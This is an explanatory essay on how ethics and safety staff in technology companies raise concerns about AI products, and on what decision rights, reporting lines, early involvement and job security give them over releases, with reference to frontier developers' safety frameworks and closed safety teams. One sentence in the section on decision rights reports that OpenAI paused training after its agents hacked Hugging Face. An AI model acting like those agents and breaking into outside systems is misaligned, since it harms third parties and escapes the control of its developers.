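In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers' own ethical concerns, whether or not they involved AI. Their 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees came from five continents, and some worked at non-profits or outside the technology industry.

The four studies found that concerns stopped at different steps, partly because the researchers looked at different people.

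| Study | People studied | Where concerns mostly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | AI ethics staff | Negotiation and the decision, after staff had measured the harm |
| Ali and colleagues | Mainly AI ethics staff | Negotiation, especially close to a launch |
| Nahar and colleagues | Data scientists and a governance team | Measurement, because data scientists saw no harm to look for |
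| Widder and colleagues | Software engineers | After engineers had noticed a problem, because they lacked the power to resolve it |

### Learning that the product exists

An ethics team in a large company usually has no product of its own. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* belonged to a team with engineers, designers and product managers, but the team had to search the company for products to work on. Ethics staff relied on friendships, workshops and what one researcher called "folk knowledge" where no rule required product teams to report their plans. One manager's team tried to track upcoming launches, but product teams sometimes kept the dates secret.

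The product teams that involved ethics staff often had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare. Ali and colleagues similarly found that ethics staff worked closely with people who cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. A company that relies on teams to invite ethics staff is therefore likely to direct their help to the teams that need it least.

Some product managers may not know whom to invite. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is very small, but the answers fit the rest of the study. Stanford HAI also mentions in its account of the research that products might be released without any input from the ethics team.

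Release reviews largely solve this problem. At the companies with the most established procedures, product teams had to complete a responsible AI review alongside their privacy, security and accessibility reviews. At one company the review was optional at first, and an ethics manager had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get people to use it. It became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment classed as a "sensitive use".

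Even when staff know about a product, they may not know which models it contains. Several interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* tried to list their company's models, along with each model's data and owner. They sometimes found that nobody understood a whole model because its developers had left. Deng and colleagues describe an older field study by Passi and Jackson, in which a lack of records about data features and metrics made a model's results ambiguous and hard to explain. A reviewer who arrives after developers have chosen the features and metrics can test the finished model, but may not be able to tell what caused a fault.

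### Measuring the harm

*Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a harm than over fixing it. A test takes some of the product team's time but doesn't force the team to give up a feature or move a date.

Staff still faced practical obstacles to measurement. One product team didn't give ethics staff a way to query the version of the system that customers used, so the ethics staff had to write software to collect its output from outside. Many companies also lacked data on users' race or sex, so staff used language, region or postcode instead. Staff at one social media company measured how much individual users' experiences differed, without sorting users into groups.

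A global company can instead have too many groups to compare at a glance. One engineer's team could divide users into hundreds of subgroups, so it looked for summary figures, such as the variance between subgroups and the number of outliers.

A simple example shows why it might need both. Suppose a recommendation system satisfies 80% of users in nine language groups but only 50% in a tenth. The average across the groups is 77%, and the variance is

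(9 × 3² + 27²)/10 = 81

Suppose another system satisfies 86% of users in five groups and 68% in the other five. The average is again 77%, and every group is nine points from it, so the variance is again 9² = 81. An engineer who saw only the variance couldn't tell the two systems apart, even though the first fails one group badly and the second serves half the groups somewhat worse.

Choosing a target is even harder. When ethics staff recommended fairness tools, engineers asked one participant in Ali and colleagues' study whether they had to reach 80% or 85%. Ethics staff often had no legal standard to give them, and couldn't get a number from a philosophical disagreement about fairness. The question was reasonable, because engineers need a target to plan their work. Without one, a product team can look at a poor result and carry on.

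Some companies also demanded very strong proof. Ali and colleagues describe an intern, James (a pseudonym), at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing the spread of content. That meant linking the platform to real-world harm and predicting the cost of that harm, using data systems not built for the purpose. James never saw strong enough evidence. Demanding such proof favours existing practice, because the product stays as it is when the evidence is missing.

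At the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, measurement often didn't begin. The governance team had written templates and training material and coached the data scientists in using them, but responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist filled in the parts of a design template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. When the researchers asked another data scientist about possible concerns, they were immediately told there were none.

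With researchers and governance staff present, people should, if anything, have mentioned the subject more often. Their silence is therefore fairly convincing evidence about this organisation, although it can't show how common such silence is elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues suspect press coverage is partly to blame. Data scientists had heard so much about race and gender bias that they saw no risk in a project that involved neither, and overlooked privacy and safety.

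The researchers then tested a way to make harms easier to notice, using a language model to write short, surprising stories about the system a person was working on. In their opening example, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The system gives low priority to a lift that hardly anyone uses, and a disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped inside. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. However, the trial only measured what people noticed during one exercise, and the researchers didn't check whether any products changed afterwards.

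### Proposing a mitigation

Someone has to pay for the changes staff propose. An interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study listed typical costs: collecting a new dataset, relabelling an old one, or finding people to run a fairness evaluation. Ethics teams often had no budget for this and asked product teams to pay from theirs.

Ethics staff also have fewer options when they are consulted late. Many product teams asked for advice only after training a model, when improving the training data would have meant starting again. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if ethics staff joined earlier. One engineer in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had adapted by concentrating on fixes that were still possible at the end. This is a sensible way to achieve something before launch, but it doesn't improve the training data.

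Late fixes can also be crude. Before public demonstrations of important new products, one company introduced a list of blocked words across its systems, and the list broke other software. An applied scientist estimated in the interviews that product teams would choose this kind of "band-aid" nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff weren't involved. That is one person's guess, but a preference for such fixes is plausible because a blocklist takes much less time than retraining a model.

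A quick fix may create a new harm. If a company blocks words for a religious or sexual minority to prevent abuse, it also stops members of that minority from talking about themselves. At one social media company, executives wanted to reduce all political and civic content, but staff responsible for the integrity of information argued that some of it was socially valuable. The proposal would have lowered the company's risk, but not necessarily the harm to the public.

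Ethics staff sometimes agreed to spread mitigations over several releases, insisting on the essential changes before launch and giving the product team longer for the rest. This lets a company deal with the worst problems without holding up a product for every fault. But the product team may keep putting off the remaining work to build new features, which interviewees said was common when that work wasn't among the team's formal goals.

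Several people told Ali and colleagues about a case where the right solution was to not use AI for the feature at all. This is probably the hardest solution to propose to a team whose job is to launch the feature, even though it can be the cheapest to build.

### Negotiating with the product team

Product managers control the time and people that a mitigation needs, but their bosses judge them on other things. Ali and colleagues identify three barriers at this step: launches, metrics and reorganisations.

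Senior leaders set launch dates, and they wanted frequent new products to satisfy investors. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, found product teams friendly, but they told her they had no time before launch. Morgan, a former engineer, thought that no vice-president had a reason to defend an ethics team that got in the way of somebody else's product.

Companies also tied promotions to a few main targets, such as revenue or monthly users, known as North Star metrics. An ethics intervention rarely raised these figures, and when it prevented a harm there was nothing to count. Some product teams feared that a fairer model would be less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often heard this objection but said that models didn't get worse in practice. Early in his career, someone had told him that getting the chief executive to adopt one North Star metric for ethics would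 change everything.

Reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Reorganisations do more damage to people who depend on personal favours than to people with formal authority.

Ethics staff responded tactfully. Dave found out who had influence in a product team and made sure that person attended when he presented results. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, picked up each team's jargon and rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". She offered to help make a better product, an aim she found everyone could support.

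Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described three arguments that worked.

The most effective argument ethics staff used was regulation, including existing or expected laws and the cost of a lawsuit. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any opposition from executives. Because of legal requirements, some companies had whole teams documenting models or reducing bias in the delivery of adverts.

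The second was product quality. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a worse product, and a social media platform that pays some creators unfairly may lose their trust. Some staff used this argument to avoid a debate about values, but many sincerely believed that ethical AI and good AI were much the same.

The third was crisis response. During elections, public unrest or a scandal, companies gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change a model. In one such period, an engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which grew into a longer project. But a team that depends on crises has to wait for harm, or at least press coverage, before it gets this freedom.

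Sometimes the two sides compromised. An applied scientist working on a generative AI product wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point. After some argument, the team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system.

### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often release a minimum viable product, a basic version with just enough features to be useful, and improve it later. Ahlawat and colleagues adapted the phrase to "minimum viable ethics", the narrow range of ethical work that survives in a company because it also serves compliance or product quality, or prevents a public relations crisis. Staff can get a good deal done within that range but have little chance of getting other ethical work done.

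A manager who worked on fairness said that if a proposal carried no legal risk in the near future and hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Another interviewee, whose team had moved from transparency and explainability to compliance, felt that the team now served the business rather than the people who would use its products. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because such a "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect the product team's main targets.

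The argument that fixing a fault will improve product quality is especially weak when the fault affects a small group. If one fault mildly annoys 20% of users and another seriously harms 0.1%, a metric that counts affected users will rank the first far higher. An ethics team that wants to help the smaller group has to find a relevant law, wait for a scandal or argue openly about values.

Ethics staff who use the company's own reasons to make their case can change products now, and a mitigation protects users whatever the manager's motive for approving it. Ahlawat and colleagues accept that such staff can bring about real change and may look radical to their coworkers, even if outsiders find them timid. Ahlawat and colleagues object to relying on this method alone.

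Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed mainly people on the ethics side of the argument, and product managers may sometimes have had good reasons to reject proposals. Nobody tested whether the rejected mitigations would have worked. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which arguments companies accept than of how much harm companies could have avoided.

### The decision

Many ethics staff knew little about what happened after the negotiation. Twelve of the 26 people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had little insight into product teams' final decisions or saw ethics as only one of many considerations in them. They could describe the measurements in detail but not how much weight anyone gave the results.

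One company with clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure brought in an applied scientist three months before a major launch and told the scientist's team, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." A company can therefore require staff to review a product without giving them any say over the outcome.

Two interviewees who worked on generative AI said that the company already knew about some problems that made the news after a launch, but had not made fixing them a priority. In those cases, staff had evidently completed the second step and the concern stalled after that, so better testing wouldn't have helped.

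Some interviewees defended launching products with known problems, arguing that a company can't foresee every fault in a new technology and has to see how people use it. One thought a release was acceptable as long as the company clearly described the product as experimental. This argument is reasonable for faults that users can recognise and avoid, but weaker when the harm falls on someone who never agreed to take part in the experiment.

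Several ethics staff, including the applied scientist who had three months to work, didn't want the final say. They saw their job as giving product managers accurate information, and thought managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This makes some sense, because a person who judges only risks could block useful products. But managers also have targets to meet, and launching a product usually helps them do so.

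Formal reviews helped at some companies. Senior leaders read the documents closely, asked how the product team had chosen its evaluation criteria and noticed results that looked cherry-picked. At a frontier developer, someone more senior may make the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes it after hearing a safety group's recommendations, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

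### A fairness metric that teams could ignore

One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* was on a team that had added a fairness metric to its company's A/B testing platform. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of a product to some users and the old version to others, then compares the results. The interviewee gave few details, so the example below uses an invented product and figures to show how such a metric can pass the early steps and fail later.

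Engineers bring their product changes to the platform themselves, so ethics staff can easily learn about each change without having to hear about it from a friend. The platform also measures the effects automatically. Suppose engineers test a new way to rank videos. The same screen shows that viewing time rises by 2% and that Spanish speakers get noticeably worse recommendations.

The engineers then need a mitigation, which the metric doesn't provide. They could train the model on more Spanish data, keep the old ranking for Spanish speakers or drop the change. Each would take time or lose some of the extra viewing.

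Negotiation may never happen. The ethics team can cover thousands of tests because it doesn't attend them, so there may be nobody present to argue for a fix. The product manager sees one number that counts towards a quarterly target and another that doesn't, and approves the change. The interviewee said getting the real metric onto the platform was one thing and "having people take action on it is another".

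To check whether a metric like this has any effect, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company set a threshold and record how often a change crosses it but still gets approval. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes cross the threshold in a year and product teams launch 20 of them, or 40%. The company would need to compare that with the launch rate for the other 950 changes. If teams launched 380 of those, also 40%, the warning would appear to have made no difference. If they launched 570, or 60%, the metric may have discouraged some launches.

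The company would also have to count changes that engineers repaired and tested again. Otherwise its records would leave out the cases in which the metric worked best. A company that already runs its tests on one platform could collect this information easily, and it would show much more about the metric's influence than the number of teams with access to it.

### The cost of speaking up

Raising a concern may harm the person who raises it, whether or not the product changes. Sam told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be loud about slowing things down, because the process had no place for it. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left when he realised that he would be the one to see a problem just before or after a launch, and would then have to tell colleagues to stop or even become a whistleblower. He said there were "no protections in place" for him.

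The risk comes partly from the other barriers. When a company has no early review, concerns appear late and cost more to address. When it has no agreed standard, a concern looks like one employee's opinion. When it rewards launches, the employee who raises a concern stands in the way of someone else's promotion. Ali and colleagues call the result the individualisation of risk, because an organisational problem becomes a danger to one person's career.

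The pressure may be worse for people from groups that already face discrimination. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said many of the people most committed to the work had experienced discrimination. She often felt she had to speak up, and some of the hostility she met reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums. She had to answer it diplomatically because she needed her colleagues' cooperation. Others mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

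These accounts show why someone might keep quiet, but not how often companies punish people who speak up. Ali and colleagues had no comparison group, such as security engineers who delayed launches. The interviews also predate California's requirement that large frontier developers give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Widder and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond ethics staff, and that even relatively powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what they tried. An engineer whose visa or health insurance depends on the job takes a much larger risk by raising a concern than one who can easily find another job. Widder and colleagues therefore want ethics programmes to help staff build collective power, because another tool for identifying problems does little for people who can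 already identify them.

### Whether the findings still hold

Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, when many technology companies were cutting staff and hurrying to add generative AI to their products. Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review covers studies published up to August 2025 and gives some reason to think conditions have improved.

Some developers now routinely test for fairness, particularly where employers help them learn the tools. More teams look for bias in training data at the start of a project. Some companies have made responsible AI checklists compulsory, set up steering committees and audited their own models. A few studies found that employers had begun to consider good documentation when judging an individual's performance. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that AI ethics had become a more important issue.

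Most of these changes help with the first two steps. The ethics team learns that a product exists from a compulsory checklist, and a trained developer can measure more of its faults. The review reports much less progress in negotiation and decisions. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams remain short of people, time and money, and staff who do extra work to compensate report burnout. Start-ups have even fewer resources. Review boards that could bring in outside experts are still rare and often lack clear authority.

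The total of 120 studies that mention low priority doesn't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. By the review's yearly counts, 107 of the studies appeared from 2023 onwards and 54 before that. If all 54 older studies mentioned low priority, then about 66 of the newer ones did, and the share fell from 100% to about 62%. But the share could also have been about 75% in both periods. Researchers who ask about obstacles will also usually hear about some, and a mention doesn't show how serious an obstacle is.

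Measurement also has weaknesses that better procedures don't remove. More than 120 studies found that practitioners, including some with responsible AI duties, lacked expertise. In one study, people tried to make a model fairer by deleting the column for users' sex, although other data can reveal the same information. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to justify the model. A survey of adoption would count both groups as users of fairness tools.

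Nahar and colleagues found one team that filled in its responsible AI templates after the work was finished, purely to show clients that it had complied. On paper, the company's staff had followed its procedure. The routine use of procedures is therefore only weak evidence that anyone uses them to change a product.

Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. The interviews typically involve engineers, user researchers and responsible AI specialists, who can describe their own work well. But where ethics staff can't see how a product team reached its decision, researchers need to interview executives, lawyers and product managers, or watch the meetings where they decide.

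The reviewers' ties to the industry and to the research they reviewed could have made them readier to see progress. Most of them work for Microsoft, which publishes its own responsible AI template. All nine have published studies that met the review's criteria, and three worked on the shadowing study. They began with 45 papers they already knew, more than a quarter of the final number. But there is no sign that they hid bad news, and they warn that the new committees and documents may become symbolic.

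Their conclusions also agree closely with those of *Minimum Viable Ethics*, which the review doesn't cite. Neither relies on the other, which makes the agreement stronger evidence. But the review draws on Ali and colleagues' study, so it can't independently confirm that study's findings.

The largest uncertainty concerns generative AI. Most of the 161 studies cover older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify. A lending model has a more definite purpose than a chatbot that people can use for almost anything, and practitioners in the newer studies struggled even to define a fair output. Responsibility is also harder to trace when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it, because the developer may have no access to the product's user data and the product company may not know how the developer trained the model. Deng and colleagues want researchers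 to study how this work happens inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce problems existing studies have missed.

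## What gives staff power over a release

Staff with the same skills can have very different influence over a product, depending on their position in the company. Four conditions seem to matter most: what decision rights they have, whom they report to, how early they get involved in the product, and how secure their post is. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another, but only someone with decision rights can settle a disagreement.

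### What practitioners wanted in 2019

People doing this work asked for versions of all four before most companies had a responsible AI team. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. All of them did some responsible AI work and directly affected machine learning products. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers recorded 11. The researchers found interviewees through referrals, so the sample probably over-represents committed and well-connected people. The four researchers came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and other groups together.

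Fourteen of the 26 worked alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Of the 15 with official roles, eight came from outside the organisation and seven moved from other work within it. Therefore, probably at most eight of the 26 were hired through an external job advert.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners and sorted their answers into common practices, emerging practices and hopes for the future. Most commonly, companies acted only after bad press or under legal pressure. Some practitioners used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Nobody was clearly accountable for the work, employers judged people on revenue, and several interviewees thought colleagues listened to them only because of their own seniority. A few organisations had review procedures, internal review boards and a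 way to take problems to management. Most interviewees said that, ideally, reviews would be compulsory before a company released new features.

The researchers then presented early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted individual employees, oversight committees, investors and board members to have a veto that nobody could overrule. They would have applied it first to the decision about whether the company should build the system at all.

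Giving many people a veto increases the chance that a good product is blocked by mistake, a problem the workshop didn't have to face. Suppose ten people can each block a product, and each wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. If they judge independently, together they will block about 40% of good products, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. But if each catches only 20% of harmful products, together they will stop about 89% of them. This trade-off makes sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but much less sense for a music recommender.

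Some of these wishes have since come true, judging by Deng and colleagues' review and by the current rules at frontier developers.

| What practitioners wanted | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory review before release | Established at some large companies |
| Internal review boards | Present at some companies, often without clear authority |
| Credit for the work in performance reviews | Reported at a few employers |
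| A protected way to report concerns | A legal duty for large frontier developers in California |
| Scrutiny by outsiders | Starting at frontier developers |
| A veto that nobody can overrule | Not available to ordinary staff in any of the three frameworks compared below |

Companies have mostly adopted the structures that produce information. They have been slower to give up control over the decision.

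### Decision rights

Staff with decision rights can delay a release without persuading the product team. A frontier developer's safety framework is the best public guide to who has this power, but it covers only the most severe risks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, hear about the decision afterwards.

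The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other developers already create. A second check is sensible here because any company in a race can make that argument. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

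The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions, so this post is the clearest example of a safety job with formal power over a release. But the rule the officer applies has become looser. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

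An employee could once argue that the policy required a pause, but now they usually have to convince two officers that the risks outweigh the benefits. The trust gained some power in April, when Anthropic (2026) gave it the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. When it updated the framework in 2025, OpenAI explained that the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

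The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board ranks above the company's leadership and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). The chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this rule the most important of 20 concessions that two state attorneys general obtained from the company. As written, the rule is a strong protection, but it helps only if a concern reaches the board.

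Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities cannot go on general release until a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | Who advises | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts and internal reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve, with the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
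| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A committee can delay a release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance bodies | None described |

In all three companies, a researcher who finds a fault can only advise. Company leaders do sometimes pause training or releases. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These pauses show that leaders can stop work, but not whether they did so because an employee objected.

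### OpenAI's advert for a Head of Preparedness

OpenAI's most prominent safety advert shows how staff can have more responsibility than authority. In December 2025, the company advertised for someone to run the work behind its Preparedness Framework, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman warned it would be "a stressful job".

OpenAI's job advert *Head of Preparedness* describes the successful applicant as the "directly responsible leader" for tests of dangerous capabilities, threat models (accounts of how someone could cause harm with a system) and mitigations. OpenAI describes the team as small and expects its head to work with people across the company. The head also sets risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This gives the head real influence, because the thresholds determine which models need extra safeguards before release.

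But the framework that the head carries out leaves the decision to the leadership, who can reject the recommendation even if the head reports that a model has crossed a threshold and has weak safeguards, and the advisory group agrees. A later OpenAI advert for a more junior post, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, describes a similar division of work, in which the team sets targets for mitigations and achieves them by "partnering with other staff".

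A company could state decision rights in one sentence of an advert, such as "You may delay a release for up to two weeks, and only the chief executive may overrule you." The adverts for communications, compliance and technical staff described earlier contain nothing like it. An applicant will learn more about decision rights by reading the company's framework alongside the advert.

### Reporting line

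A concern usually has to go through several managers, each of whom can pass it on, soften it or drop it. If each of four managers passes on 80% of concerns, 41% will reach the top (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). With two managers, 64% will. Real managers don't drop concerns at random, because a manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to drop the ones that would delay it. That manager may also write the performance review of the person who raised them.

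There is little evidence for the argument that reporting lines affect how much power staff have over a release. IAPP counted how often AI governance leaders report to the general counsel or the chief executive, but did not measure which arrangement led to more changes in products. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees relied on personal relationships to get around the official hierarchy, which suggests that the hierarchy often failed them but doesn't show that a different boss would have helped.

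A second route, through a reporting channel, can partly replace a good boss. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its scaling policy, and at least one executive who can receive reports does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer can go to a board member. The board also gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those that turned out to be unfounded. This channel is for breaches of the policy, but a release can comply with every rule and still worry the person who tested it. For such concerns, Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and invites internal criticism, although the two officers can disagree with all of it.

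An advert often names the department and sometimes the boss, so it shows where a job sits in the company better than it shows what the jobholder has the right to decide. This information may soon be out of date. The Head of Preparedness job was in OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation in December 2025, and by July 2026 the company had moved safety back into research.

### Early involvement

Staff who join a project early can change its design before anyone has spent much on it. Of the four conditions, early involvement has the most consistent support from interviews. The Chinese red teamers and the American ethics staff worked in very different settings, but both met more resistance when they raised findings late. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed justified their work to their employers by arguing that reducing a risk is much cheaper before launch than after.

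Work done late in a model's development can still be useful. In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were headed for deployment, and their results led the companies to form full-time teams. The volunteers sometimes risked their careers to do this.

Controls applied only at public launch can come too late for frontier models, because the developer's own staff and agents may have used the model for months. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. The public may hear later, because Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that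 a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

Staff who are involved in a release but have no authority over it can still achieve nothing. One applied scientist's company asked for a review three months before launch and dismissed the findings in advance. Of the conditions that give staff power, adverts reveal involvement best, because duties such as testing a model during training or collecting reviews before a launch show an applicant roughly when the work starts.

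### Security of the post

Employees who fear losing their jobs have a reason to object less often. Colleagues also have little reason to give way to a team that may not exist in six months, and several well-known teams have not lasted.

| Team | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the remaining members |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Meta moved most members to its generative AI product group |
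| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders left, and OpenAI spread the work across its research groups |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | OpenAI moved members to other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI moved members to other divisions |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly split up the team, but disputes that it disbanded it |

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. The newsletter Platformer reported that a reorganisation in 2022 reduced it to seven, and that the company laid them off in March 2023. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. The team it closed had helped product designers work out what those rules meant for their products.

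The loss of the Preparedness team is the most relevant to the advert. Dent (2026) covered it in August in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, only seven months after OpenAI had advertised for someone to lead and strengthen the programme. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls it the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart. It would be the fourth if we include the mission alignment team, whose closure Çıtak (2026) reported in February in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.

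The leaders also changed often, so high pay evidently doesn't make a safety post secure. Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research role the next year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Another official responsible for catastrophic risk stepped down in April 2025. By August 2026, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had left, and so had the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, who had taken that post only a year before, Calcalist reported.

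These cases don't show how often safety teams close, because journalists report closures but seldom report teams that continue. Most also come from one company, which was reorganising much else at the time. A closure doesn't prove that the work stopped, since reassigned staff may continue the same research. But remaining staff can see from the closures that neither a public commitment nor a high profile protects a team.

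Contracts and policies protect individuals better than teams. Anthropic promises people who report breaches protection from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These promises don't prevent it from closing a department. An advert will hardly ever reveal that a post is at risk, because an employer that expects to abolish it has no reason to say so. An applicant could ask how many people have held the job, how long each stayed and where they went.

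### Moving specialists into product teams

Companies often defend these closures by saying that responsible AI works better inside product teams. Platformer reported that a Microsoft executive told the ethics and society team in 2022 that the company was putting more of the effort into its product teams. Meta likewise said that most of its team would keep working on responsible AI.

A good argument for embedding ethics specialists in product teams is that they get involved early. They attend design meetings, know the launch date and don't have to search the company for models to review. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that roles embedded in product groups helped them, as did roles that work across several groups. Ethics staff who have no say over a product and learn about it at the last minute might reasonably prefer to move into a product team.

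The move also changes which products get help. Suppose a central team of 12 specialists divides its time equally among 60 products, giving each one day a week. If the company instead puts one specialist full-time in each of 12 product teams, those products get five times as much attention and the other 48 get none. The effect depends on whether the company picks the riskiest products or the ones whose managers asked for help.

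The greater loss is independence. After the move, the product manager may set the specialist's priorities and judge her performance, and any launch she delays will be her own colleagues'. The move also leaves nobody to compare products. If one team accepts an error rate that another rejected, a central group might notice, but 12 separate specialists may not.

The companies' argument for integration fits Microsoft less well than Meta, because specialists it has laid off can't bring their knowledge into a product team. Integration has another weakness for Superalignment, because a product group with a launch next month will find it easy to postpone research on systems that don't exist yet.

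A company can avoid much of this conflict by placing specialists in product teams while a central head still sets their pay and hears their disagreements. The specialists are then involved early, but the product manager is not their only boss. The central head must also be able to take disagreements to someone with the authority to decide, or the outcome will be the same. When a company announces that it is moving specialists into product teams, who writes their performance reviews is therefore a better sign of its intentions than where they sit.

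### Whether to leave or stay

Some employees conclude that no arrangement inside the company will be enough. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He also asked other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

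Coxon worked on pretraining the company's models, not on a safety team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His main worry was AI that can improve itself without people, and the pressure to win. A release review can do little about that concern because it is an objection to the company's whole strategy, not to a fault in one model.

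Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity to leave, so it is hard to argue that he spoke for financial gain. His case also shows that leaving can mean losing equity.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He did so while working there, which is some evidence that senior staff at Anthropic can speak frankly in public without resigning, though a junior employee might not feel as free.

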